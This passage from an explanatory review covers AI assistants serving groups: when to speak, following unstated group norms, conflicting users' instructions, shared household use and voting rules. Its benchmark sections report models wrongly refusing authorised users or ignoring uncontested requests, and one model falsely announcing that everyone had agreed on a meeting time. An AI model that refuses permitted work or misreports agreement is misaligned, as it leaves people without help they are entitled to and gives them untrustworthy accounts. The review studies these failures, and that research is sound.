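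In the live version, 46.4% of the models' choices came before anyone's acceptable range began, and only 1.0% came after every range had ended. Outsiders were too early 39.7% of the time. The models can evidently recognise a good moment once they have seen what follows it, but they often choose too early in the live version.

A small chance of error at each turn adds up over many turns, which helps to explain this. If a model has a 3% chance of wrongly choosing to speak at each turn, and the acceptable range for its message starts after 20 turns, the chance that it speaks too soon is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

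In 92.8% of cases, a model's written reasoning justified posting a message on the grounds that it was relevant to the current turn. Only 0.14% of the justifications considered waiting for a better moment. The instructions may be partly to blame, since they told the model to decide whether to insert the message now and didn't mention that a better moment might come. Wang and colleagues suggest testing other wordings.

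The models compare better with outsiders than the averages suggest. The best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, matched a participant's best turn 32.8% of the time, compared with 23.7% for outsiders. The outsiders' score is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives the number of their choices as 192 in one place and 331 in another. The models and the outsiders were both trying to match judgments that participants made with hindsight. Nobody knows how well the participants would have done live, or whether a message posted at the "best" turn would have improved the discussion.

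### Picking up a group's manners

Manners involve what an assistant says as well as when it speaks. A group of friends may answer bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy, and a newcomer who offers condolences each time will seem odd. The friends may never have stated these normative expectations, so an assistant has to infer them from how people behave.

Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, tested whether models can follow a group's unstated norms. They used 38 invented group chats of 20 to 34 messages, each with one hidden norm. In one chat, members answered yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no". In others, they never apologised for obvious mistakes, or always named a risk before agreeing to a plan. Two or three messages in each chat demonstrated the norm. The model then replied to a final message, and another model judged whether the reply followed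 the norm. Each model replied three times and passed if at least two replies complied.

The researchers kept only chats in which a standard assistant would break the norm if it replied without seeing those examples, so low scores are partly a result of the design. They tested eight models under four sets of instructions. The table shows the results with no hint and with a hint that the chat might contain a repeated pattern or norm.

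| Model | No hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

Each chat is worth 2.6 percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the large gains by the top models are harder to dismiss. The two best models could work out most of the norms but didn't usually follow them until the instructions mentioned that a norm might exist. A gentler instruction to fit the group's tone and local habits didn't help on average. Models told outright to find similar earlier messages and copy the pattern could score close to perfect. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from models not treating the norms as binding, and less from an inability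 to detect them.

In real groups, newcomers also learn from disapproval. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) put six models into simulated chats with three or four other members, all played by another language model. The members followed a hidden norm and, if the model broke it, might call out the mistake, make an oblique remark, post a disapproving emoji, change the subject, ignore the message or mockingly imitate it. The researchers ran 6,000 chats of at most eight rounds each.

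The main measure was how often a model backed down within three turns of a rebuke. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 84.3% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.7%, and Mistral Medium 3.1, the lowest scorer, 57.6%. Models responded to direct criticism 80.4% of the time but to mockery only 61.4%. An apology counted as backing down, so a model could score well by apologizing and then repeating the mistake. A separate measure partly addresses this. Claude and Gemini tended to make fewer mistakes after their first one if they had seen more examples of the norm beforehand. The other four models showed no such link.

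SCENE's 14 norms come in opposing pairs, which makes it possible to tell whether a model has learned a group's norms or is following its own habits. Models complied 99.3% of the time in groups that expected first names, but only 64.3% of the time in groups that expected formal address. They also did better in groups that wanted full answers than in groups that wanted short ones. An assistant that is casual and talkative by habit will appear to have learned the norms of any group that prefers that style.

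### Groups that disagree about manners

Neither test includes a divided group. SCENE tells every simulated member that the whole group shares the norm and instructs each one to enforce it. LoSoNA has one norm per chat and acknowledges that real groups often have overlapping or conflicting norms.

This omission matters because the behaviour that SCENE rewards could be a fault in a divided group. Suppose two members of a chat want one-line answers and two want full explanations. The assistant explains something at length and someone mocks it, so it switches to short answers, and someone else complains that it has become unhelpful. If it changes its style after every complaint, it will earn a perfect score for responding to disapproval, but none of the four will be able to predict what it will do, because its style will depend on who complained last.

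Before adapting to a complaint, the assistant would need to work out whether it expressed the group's norm or one person's taste. The assistant could record what each member accepts and look for overlap, as with timing. A one-line answer followed by an offer to explain might satisfy all four. If one side insisted on nothing but "yes" or "no", there would be no overlap, and the assistant would need another basis for choosing, such as whether one of them has authority over its behavior.

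A voice assistant would first have to know who is speaking. *MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents in recorded conversations with three people. In one task, the agent played a simple game in which it should speak only after the opposing team's leader. The agents scored between 46% and 53%, and guessing would score 50%. In a different task, most agents replied nearly every time someone addressed them by name, but an agent that never stayed silent would do the same.

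A text model scored 49% when it read the transcript without speaker labels and 98% with them, so the rules of the game were not the main obstacle. Five of the voice agents were told that several people might be present, but their turn-taking was still close to chance. An agent that can't tell the members' voices apart can't keep track of their different expectations either. The recordings were also easier than a real room, with distinct voices, no background noise and nobody talking over anyone else.

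### Training an assistant to wait

Training can make a model much quieter. For *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) generated 16,000 artificial group conversations, labelled each turn by whether the assistant should speak or stay silent, and trained several models on these labels. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which they also trained by reinforcement learning with an extra penalty for interrupting.

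| Version | Spoke when it should have been silent | Silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.1% | 12.8% |
| Trained on labelled examples | 4.4% | 52.1% |
| Then trained by reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 18.6% |

At these rates, the three versions would interrupt about 37, 2 and 11 times over 50 turns that call for silence. The second version would suit the friend who dislikes corrections, and the third might suit the one who wants them. Neither is simply better, and the labels are no help in choosing between them because they allow only one right answer per turn. A model trained on these labels doesn't learn that two members might want different things.

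Reinforcement learning also needs a measure of success, and An argues that assistants in open-ended settings have no shared, validated one. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, used human judgments to build a substitute. They recorded 144 groups of three people discussing a policy, negotiating over money and choosing a charity, with an AI facilitator that followed instructions the researchers had written. A language model then wrote its own rules for facilitating, based on the conversations and the participants' feedback. Another model compared each new version of the rules with the previous one.

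The researchers had tuned this judge to match the majority view of human annotators. Annotators agreed with one another only 47% of the time, so some of them often disagreed with the majority. An earlier version of the judge, which agreed less well with people, had led to a rule that no annotator wanted, requiring the facilitator to speak after a fixed number of turns.

The final playbook had 53 rules, many of them about when to hold back. In recorded conversations, the judge preferred decisions made with the playbook to the original facilitator's 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. With 154 new groups, the facilitator using the playbook spoke 24.7% less often, and people rated friction at 1.42 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.60 before. Ratings also varied less within groups.

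Speaking less had drawbacks. In the negotiations, the share of agreed deals that left some of the available money unallocated rose from 2.3% to 8.7%. An assistant could easily have pointed out this mistake, although the numbers are small and the difference may be due to chance. People also rated the new facilitator as less helpful to the group's productivity, and members of the same group disagreed more about how helpful it was. The second set of participants were already more sceptical of AI facilitators, which explains only part of the drop. Liu and colleagues didn't assign groups to the two facilitators at random, so other differences between the groups may also have affected the results.

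Some participants had looked forward to having an AI facilitator but were dissatisfied with it. The new facilitator spoke 3.5 times on average in their conversations, compared with 4.1 times in the conversations of those who had looked forward to it and were satisfied. All participants answered questions about their attitude to AI facilitation before the session, but the facilitator did not have access to their answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the facilitator could have served the dissatisfied participants better by speaking more in their groups, or whether the other members would have minded.

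## Conflicting instructions from several users

When no reply suits everyone in a group, an assistant has to decide whose instructions to follow. An AI's principals are the people whose instructions or interests it is supposed to serve, and developers have designed most assistants as if they had only one.

### Built for one user

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how developers format conversations and train models on them. A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role, usually system (for background instructions), user or assistant. If three colleagues write to the same assistant, the software typically puts all their messages into the user role and adds their names to the text. The model then has to work out that "my budget" in one line and "my budget" in the next refer to different people's budgets.

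Training reinforces the assumption. Developers first train a model to imitate one good reply to each conversation. They then ask people which of two replies they prefer, and fit a reward model that gives each reply a single score. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a brief answer and 40% a full one. Under the usual formula, the brief answer gets a score about 0.4 higher. The reward model would learn the same gap if every rater leaned only slightly towards brevity, so the score can't show that two groups want different things.

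### Weights, precedence and access

Yang and her co-authors describe an assistant with several principals as choosing the action a that maximises a weighted sum:

w₁ × U₁(a) + w₂ × U₂(a) + … + w_N × U_N(a)

U₁(a) is how well the action serves the first user, taking account of her task, privacy and preferences, and w₁ is her priority. The assistant may choose only actions that satisfy precedence rules, which forbid granting a request that conflicts with one from somebody of higher authority, and access rules, which forbid revealing private information to people who aren't entitled to it.

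The precedence rule matters because weights alone may not protect the person in charge. Suppose a chief executive with a weight of 3 wants a project halted, and four engineers with a weight of 1 each want it to continue. If each person gets a utility of 1 from having their way and 0 otherwise, the weighted sum is 3 for halting and 4 for continuing, which favours the engineers. A precedence rule forbids continuing, so the assistant halts the project however many engineers object.

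### Choosing instructions and carrying them out

The researchers built a benchmark called Muses-Bench from three simplified cases of this problem and tested 26 models on it. The first case concerns conflicting instructions. Two to ten invented employees each make a request, and the model receives their authority levels, from 1 for an intern to 10 for the most senior executives.

One test asks the model which requests it would accept. Its score, known as F1, penalises both accepting the wrong requests and refusing the right ones:

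F1 = 2 × (correctly accepted) ÷ (number accepted + number it should have accepted)

If a model should accept five requests but accepts four, three of them correctly, it scores 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 5), or 0.67. A separate test has the model carry out the instructions and measures how many checkable requirements it meets, such as keeping a report under 100 words. The table gives percentages for six of the models, including results for the other two cases.

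| Model | Choosing instructions (F1) | Carrying them out | Secrets kept | Authorised users served | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.2 | 34.5 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 22.9 |

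The best models usually choose correctly. GPT-5.2 did badly mainly because it accepted only 46% of the requests it should have. Many of its simulated users would have seen it ignore instructions that nobody had contradicted.

Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol met 94.2% of the requirements when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. GLM-5.3 fell from 94.2% to 91.2%, and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86% to 62%.

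A further check suggests that the disagreement between users lowered the scores of only some models. Yang and colleagues took the scenarios with conflicts and gave four models the top-ranked person's request on its own. Qwen3 30B improved from 60.2% to 71.2%, and GPT-4o mini from 49.7% to 55.5%. GPT-5.2 barely changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 73.6% to 66.5%. The other users' requests therefore weren't what limited those two models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't among the four, so it isn't clear how much of its drop came from the conflict itself.

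Giving models fuller rules also had mixed results. These rules added a verified list of everyone's identity, role and authority, along with a procedure for settling conflicts. With them, Qwen3 30B gained 7.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 5.8, and the other two models showed no reliable change.

A model may also assume that seniority determines authority. In another version, the person with the most junior title had the highest authority, and the instructions explained that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 70.3% to 63.6%. An intern running a project would expect the assistant to follow her instructions, but some models may still favor her manager's.

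### Protecting secrets and serving authorised users

In the second case, the model guards restricted information, such as a salary database, and has a list of who may see it. An HR director on the list asks for the total salary bill, while an engineer who isn't on it asks about possible pay cuts. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who learn nothing restricted, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who get what they asked for.

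A model that refuses everyone scores 100% for privacy and 0% for utility, so neither score is very informative without the other. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost no secrets but failed to serve about four in ten authorised users. Claude Sonnet 5 served more of them but leaked secrets more often.

Which of these is better depends on how bad a leak is. With 100 authorised and 100 unauthorised users each, at the benchmark's rates, GPT-5.6 Sol would wrongly withhold information from about 40 people and leak it to almost nobody, while Claude Sonnet 5 would withhold it from about 16 and leak it to about 9. Claude Sonnet 5 is the better choice only if a leak is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That might be true of a draft seating plan, but hardly of a salary database. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so a model can protect information without wrongly refusing as many authorised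 users as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Much of the excess caution came from having several people in the conversation. When Yang and her co-authors removed the other speakers, GPT-5.2 served authorised users 99.5% of the time, up from 60.3%. Yet the model wrote a separate reply to each person, so it could have answered the HR director without revealing anything to the engineer.

Privacy also tended to weaken as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% by the tenth. A company that tested only the model's first reply would overestimate how well it keeps secrets.

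### Finding a time for everyone

In the third case, the participants have equal weight and the model has to arrange a meeting. In half of the 216 scenarios everyone states their availability at the start, and in the other half the model has to ask. A meeting counts as a success only if the time suits everyone who must attend. GLM-5.3, the best model, succeeded in 80.1% of scenarios, with a rate of 85.2% when people gave their availability at the start and 75.0% when they didn't.

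In one failure, Llama 3 70B proposed Wednesday at 10:30 to six people. Rupert replied that he could do only 11:00 or 14:00, and Oliver said he could manage 11:00 or 13:00. The model then announced that everyone agreed on 10:30. It could instead have asked the other four about 11:00, which suited both men.

The hard part seems to be keeping track of separate people. When a single organiser answered for everyone from the same calendars, four models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 63.0% to 94.4% in scenarios where availability was known from the start. Success also fell as the group grew towards 20 people.

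These percentages don't show how often assistants would succeed in real offices. Another language model played the participants, and replacing it with a weaker one lowered success by 3 to 28 points. Assistants newer than any of the 26 tested are already in use.

### When nobody agrees who is in charge

Muses-Bench gives the model a ranking of users, or a list of people with access, and tests whether the model follows it. Yang and colleagues call their fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They argue that real authority should come from an explicit, inspectable policy based on ownership, delegation or consent, and that users should be able to contest decisions. Ranking people by seniority alone could reinforce the power that senior staff already have.

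Members of real groups often disagree about who outranks whom. A designer may think she has the final say on a web page, while the head of sales thinks he does. Some groups, such as flatmates, have no ranking. A model could score 100% on the benchmark and still follow someone the rest of the group doesn't recognise as being in charge. The benchmark also doesn't require the model to weigh strong wishes against mild ones or to learn what each person wants. Researchers study the second problem as multi-principal assistance games.

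### What developers' rules say

AI developers publish rules for whose instructions their models should follow, but these rules mostly rank types of sources. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the highest authority to rules that nobody can override. Next come OpenAI's system-level instructions, the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally default guidelines, which a user can change (OpenAI, 2025). Two members of a group chat are both at the user level, so this order does not rank one above the other.

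When two instructions at the same level contradict each other, the later one replaces the earlier one. This is sensible when one person changes her mind. But suppose Ana tells a shared assistant to book the early train, and Ben then tells it to book the late one. Read literally, the rule means the assistant should follow whoever wrote last, so Ana could get the early train by repeating her instruction.

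Under another part of the Spec, limits that an assistant has agreed with someone for a task, such as a budget, stand until the original user or developer approves a change. If Ana set a limit of $400 and Ben later asks the assistant to spend $600, this rule could favour Ana, whereas the first rule favours Ben. The Spec also tells the assistant to consider the likely preferences of everyone with a stake and to ask before doing anything costly if an instruction seems mistaken or its source is unclear, so the assistant has good reason to check with both of them. A developer, whose instructions outrank those of users, can also settle the matter in advance, for example by having the assistant take spending limits only from the trip's organiser.

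The Spec considers people other than the user who may be listening. If a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the assistant should avoid a flat no, because the user may be a parent with a child beside them. The Spec recommends saying that some people believe and some don't, which gives the parent a true answer without spoiling the story for the child.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes in later updates, including one in August 2026, on topics such as teenagers, false premises and being clear about a model's limits. None of these changes concerns disagreements between users.

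Anthropic's comparable document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its model, Claude. Anthropic also uses the document in training. *Understanding Principals*, a chapter on an unofficial website about the document, lists three main types of principal: Anthropic, which has the most authority; operators, the businesses that build products on Claude; and users. As with OpenAI's levels, these types alone don't determine which of two users should prevail.

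OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which also has features such as memory and custom instructions. In November 2025 the company launched group chats in ChatGPT, which let people add up to 20 users, according to Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025). OpenAI said that ChatGPT would judge from the conversation when to reply, and that people could set custom instructions for each chat. Those instructions applied to the whole chat, so if one member wanted long answers and another wanted short ones, they had to agree on the instructions or leave ChatGPT to reconcile their preferences.

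OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* calls group chats a pilot and says nobody has been able to start or join one since 9 July 2026. The company says it ended them to keep the product simple.

Workplace products rely more on permissions, which administrators set before any conversation begins. In the business version of ChatGPT, a member's access to a model depends on permissions that administrators can review. Since June 2026, administrators have also been able to choose when ChatGPT must ask before it uses a connected app. By default, it can read from the app without asking but asks before important actions. Such settings determine what each colleague may do with the assistant, but they don't resolve a disagreement between two colleagues who are both allowed to edit a document and want it to say different things.

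### Ranking, asking or answering separately

Suppose Mia, from marketing, tells her company's assistant to publish an announcement today, but Leo, from legal, tells it to wait until Monday.

Ranking the users by role gives an immediate answer, and anyone who knows the ranking can predict it. But a single ranking rarely fits every question. Leo should probably prevail if the announcement might break a contract, and Mia if the dispute is about which day gets the most readers. The assistant would need to know what each is in charge of and what the disagreement is about. If it misjudges either, its decision will surprise the person it overrules.

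The assistant could ask the two of them to settle it, which makes sense when a mistake would be serious and neither clearly has authority. But asking favors Leo, who wanted the announcement held. It stays unpublished while they argue, so he can get his way by not replying. A deadline would help only if both knew in advance what the assistant would do when it passed. Frequent questions also burden people, who may start approving them without reading.

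When users give conflicting instructions, the assistant can avoid choosing between them if it can give each person a different answer. If Mia wants a one-line summary of the contract and Leo wants a full one, it can send each of them the version they asked for. But if Mia wants an announcement published and Leo wants it withheld, the assistant can't do both.

Separate answers can also cause surprises. ChatGPT's Data plugin, which answers questions about a company's data, runs each query with the existing permissions of the person's connected account, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. If Mia can see sales in every region and a colleague can see only one, they may ask the same question and bring different totals to a meeting. Both totals would be correct, but the assistant should state which regions each covers.

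None of the three methods is best for every request, and the Muses-Bench experiments didn't compare them. A reasonable order is to answer each user separately where the answers can differ, use a ranking where the people involved accept it, and otherwise ask before doing anything hard to undo. The assistant still has to judge which situation it is in.

### Sharing an assistant at home

Homes seldom have a written hierarchy, and people who live together can often see or hear what others ask an assistant. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were designed around one person but came to involve others. It identified 118 distinct risks, only six of them in households and families, so the evidence about homes is still limited.

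Some problems arise when an assistant mixes up people's histories and personalises its answers for the wrong person. Researchers have tested systems that recognise each speaker and keep separate profiles. These help an assistant keep track of the fact that one resident likes the living room at 18 degrees and another at 22, but they don't settle which temperature to choose when both are at home.

In other cases, users disagree about who may see what. When families share an assistant, parents can read their children's prompts, and some inspect the history, screen questions or require permission. A parent may think the assistant should allow this, while a teenager may think it should keep her questions private. Proposals include separate profiles, with different levels of supervision and notifications about a child's use. Notifying parents only of serious risks would give each of them part of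 what they want, but they would first have to agree on which risks are serious.

Adults who share an account, sometimes to split the cost of a subscription, change how they use it by leaving out sensitive details, editing their prompts, deleting their history or moving to a private account. In some cases, a private question about a disagreement was later used in a confrontation with the person it was about. People who share an account may expect the assistant to treat each conversation as private, but the product treats everyone who logs in as the same user.

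### People affected by someone else's assistant

An assistant can also affect people who don't use it. Chen and her co-authors distinguish two ways this happens, the first of which is through information. A person who connects her email, messages and calendar to an assistant also gives it access to what her friends have written to her. The assistant may combine scattered details to infer something sensitive about a friend who never agreed to this and may not know that she uses an assistant.

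The second is through microphones and cameras. Note-taking assistants record everyone in a meeting, and wearable devices pick up people nearby. Sometimes an assistant mistakes a bystander's remark for part of its user's request and acts on it. But a bystander who wants to object has no way to give the assistant an instruction.

A ranking of principals does little for non-users, who aren't on it. OpenAI's Spec partly makes up for this by telling the assistant to prefer actions that cause little disruption to users and non-users. But the assistant can follow that advice only if it can tell that its actions affect non-users.

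Researchers have tried to build in some protection. Some systems record only their owner's voice or filter out other speakers, and one crops images before uploading them so that they show less of the surroundings. Others limit what an assistant discloses according to who will receive it and why. Overall, though, the studies had implemented or tested a response to only 32 of the 118 risks. For another 70 they only proposed one, and for the remaining 16 Chen and colleagues found none. (These figures reflect what researchers have chosen to study, not how often people come to harm.)

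Many of the proposals aim to give bystanders a say through visible signs that a device is recording, requests for consent and ways to opt out. At present, bystanders often depend on the owner to warn them or to stop recording in sensitive places, and the owner may forget. An automatic opt-out wouldn't rely on the owner's memory, but to recognise people who have opted out, the device might have to store information about them. A filter that recognises only the owner's voice avoids this problem, but it misses what other people say in a meeting that everyone has agreed to record.

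## Combining conflicting expectations into one choice

A ranking of users can't settle a disagreement between people of equal standing, so the AI needs an aggregation rule to turn their expectations into one act. Which rules make sense depends on whether the AI is combining predictions or preferences.

People can state their predictions about what an AI will do as probabilities. A 20% chance means the same thing whoever gives it, so it is reasonable to average one person's 20% with another's 60%. Preferences are harder to compare. If one friend rates a reply 8 out of 10 and another rates it 5, the first may like it more or may just give higher marks in general. Many voting rules avoid this problem by using only the order in which people rank the options.

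The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* covers the aggregation of preferences, welfare and judgments separately. Results on opinion pooling apply to predictions, while Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem apply to preferences. The discursive dilemma arises when people vote yes or no on several connected questions.

### Three rules in one corridor

Suppose a robot meets two people in a corridor and can go left, go right or wait. Observer A thinks it will probably go left, and observer B thinks it will probably go right. The table shows the probability each observer assigns to each act and how three rules score each act.

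| Act | Observer A | Observer B | Average probability | Average logarithm | Lower probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −1.64 | 0.05 |
| Right | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.40 | −1.64 | 0.05 |
| Wait | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.20 |

Averaging the probabilities, or linear pooling, produces a tie between left and right and ranks waiting last. Averaging their natural logarithms, or logarithmic pooling, narrowly favours waiting. An observer's surprise at an act is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave it. Surprise is zero for an act the observer was sure would happen and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A's surprise is 0.29 if the robot goes left and 3.00 if it goes right, so logarithmic pooling heavily penalises acts that any observer thought very unlikely.

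The third rule protects whichever observer would be more surprised. It compares the lower probability in each row and favors waiting by a wide margin.

The logarithmic rule's choice can change when the probabilities shift by one percentage point, and no observer model built from a few seconds of video is that accurate. If each observer had given the unexpected side a probability of 0.06 and waiting 0.19, either side would score −1.55 and waiting −1.66, so the robot would move.

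Unequal weights also change the result. If A has a weight of 0.6 and B 0.4, perhaps because A is carrying something heavy, left scores −1.37, right −1.91 and waiting still −1.61. The robot goes left, as it would with any weight for A above about 0.51. Left also beats right under the linear rule, by 0.47 to 0.33. The third rule has no weights, so under it the robot still waits.

All three calculations treat equal surprises as equally harmful. In practice, someone who doesn't expect the robot to wait loses a second or two, while someone who doesn't expect it to turn towards her may walk into it. The lower risk of harm is a better reason for the robot to wait than a difference of 0.03 in the average logarithm.

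### What the pooling rules preserve

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare these rules by the properties they satisfy. If everyone assigns the same probabilities to every act, linear and logarithmic pooling both return those probabilities, but the two rules differ when people disagree.

With linear pooling, the group's probability for an event depends only on the probabilities people give that event. When there are more than two possible outcomes, no other kind of rule has this property and also preserves unanimous opinions. Logarithmic pooling doesn't have this property. In the corridor, both observers gave waiting a probability of 0.20, but the logarithmic rule, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one, gives 0.34 for waiting and 0.33 each for left and right.

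If the designer had listed only two acts, "move" and "wait", both observers would have given them 0.80 and 0.20, and the logarithmic rule would have produced the same numbers. Splitting "move" into left and right lowers its score because the observers disagree about the side. This is sensible because the robot can't move without choosing a side, but it also means that whoever writes the list of acts influences the choice.

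Logarithmic pooling has a different advantage, which statisticians call being externally Bayesian. When everyone receives the same new information, the AI gets the same result whether it updates each person's probabilities and then combines them, or combines them first and then updates the combined probabilities. Suppose A and B both see a trolley blocking the left side. The table shows the probabilities for the two remaining acts.

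| Method | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, combining first and then updating | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Linear, updating each observer first | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Logarithmic, in either order | 0.49 | 0.51 |

With linear pooling, the robot would go right if it kept one model of "the average observer", but would wait if it kept a model of each person. Designers who use a single model of "the human" to save effort may therefore change what the robot does. Dietrich and List add that a rule sensitive to order lets someone manipulate the result by choosing when to release information. As *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports, no formula can be externally Bayesian and also give consistent results when someone merges or splits the options. (A rule that simply copies one person's opinion is a trivial exception.)

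Logarithmic pooling rules out any act to which even one observer assigns zero probability, however likely the others think it is. If A is certain that the robot will go left and B is certain that it will go right, every act scores zero and the rule can't select one. Designers can set a minimum probability, such as 1%, but the lower they set it, the closer each observer comes to having a veto.

Much of this theory was written for panels of experts trying to establish a fact. The robot in the corridor decides for itself which way to go, so it has no such fact to establish. An AI does need accuracy when it asks people about the world, for instance which side pedestrians usually take in a particular station. Agreement can then count as extra evidence. If three residents are each 90% sure of "left" on the basis of separate experience, and either side seemed equally likely beforehand, multiplying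 their probabilities and rescaling gives more than 99%, while averaging gives 90%.

### Arrow's theorem and rankings

Preferences raise further problems even when everyone states them honestly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options. The voters could be colleagues in a group chat, and the options could be ways for their assistant to handle a factual mistake.

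| Number of colleagues | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Public correction | Private message | Silence |
| 4 | Public correction | Silence | Private message |
| 9 | Private message | Silence | Public correction |
| 4 | Silence | Public correction | Private message |
| 2 | Silence | Private message | Public correction |

Three well-known voting rules pick three different winners:

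- **Borda count** gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Silence wins with 25 points, ahead of private messages with 24 and public corrections with 20.
- **Instant runoff** eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is silence. Public corrections then beat private messages by 12 to 11.
- **Ranked pairs** looks at each pair of options. A majority prefers public corrections to private messages (12 to 11), private messages to silence (13 to 10), and silence to public corrections (15 to 8). These majorities go round in a circle, so the rule ignores the narrowest one, and private messages win.

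Each colleague's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. An assistant that compared the options in pairs by majority vote would always have a reason to switch, because whichever option it chose would lose to another.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid all such difficulties. The rule should accept any set of individual rankings and produce a complete, consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, so should the group. And the group's order for two options should depend only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever anyone else wants. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) covers the result in detail.)

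Voting rules used in practice usually violate the last condition, which makes their results somewhat less predictable. Under the Borda count, private messages come second to silence, so a colleague who had seen the scores would expect the assistant to send one if company policy ruled out silence. But if the assistant removed silence from the ballot and counted again, public corrections would win 12 to 11.

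Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out averaging probabilities, because probabilities contain more information than rankings. Adding up people's ratings avoids the theorem for the same reason, but it requires assuming that one person's 8 means the same as another's.

### Reasons to misstate what you want

People may also have a reason to lie. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if three or more outcomes are possible, every voting rule without a dictator will sometimes reward a voter for misstating her preferences. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three people rating a chatbot's reply from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If she gives it a 3, the average is 5, but she can lower the average to 4 by giving it a 0.

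Using the median (the middle rating) removes this incentive, because the median is 6 whether she answers 0 or 3. The median also works for other choices along a single scale, such as how far from a group a robot should stop, if each person wants the result as close as possible to her own ideal. It doesn't work for choices with no natural order, such as which of three colleagues an assistant should help first.

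The theorem is about preferences, but people can also lie about predictions if their answers affect what the AI does. If observer A wants the robot to go left, she can claim to be 98% sure that it will and give right and waiting 1% each. All three rules in the corridor example would then choose left. The robot would do better to infer people's expectations from how they walk, though some may learn to mislead it that way too.

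*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that act on people's behalf and have to infer their goals by watching them. When a robot acts for several people, it combines their goals, for example by maximising the sum of their payoffs or the payoff of the person who does worst.

In a simulated grid, two people each showed a robot one route, and it inferred a single set of goals from both. The second person did best by taking the route she really preferred when their goals were similar, but she did better by taking a misleading route when their goals differed. Misleading routes also make the robot harder to predict, because even someone who knows what everyone really wants may not know what they pretended to want.

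People have less reason to mislead the robot if the demonstration itself matters to them. A warehouse worker who spends a morning directing a robot to the wrong shelves loses a morning's work. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) analysed a vote by three people on three options. If people only announced their choices, a third of the possible preferences gave them a reason to lie. If the demonstration mattered to them as much as the robot's later choice, the share fell to one ninth. The earlier paper gives a smaller reduction, of one ninth instead of two ninths. This remedy would help little in a group chat, where exaggerating takes almost no effort.

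### Voting on one question at a time

An assistant could avoid ranking whole policies by asking its users a series of yes-or-no questions, but the majority's answers may contradict one another. Suppose three friends agree that their assistant should post a correction if and only if the mistake matters to their plans and the chat is the right place to raise it, and then they vote on each question.

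| Friend | Does the mistake matter? | Is the chat the right place? | Should the assistant post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each friend's answers are consistent, but a majority says each condition holds and a majority also says the assistant should not post. Social choice theorists call this the discursive dilemma. The assistant posts the correction if it follows the votes on the two conditions, but stays silent if it follows the vote on the conclusion. Someone who knows how all three friends voted still can't predict what it will do without knowing which votes it follows. An assistant that stored all three results and looked up whichever seemed relevant might post one day and stay silent the next.

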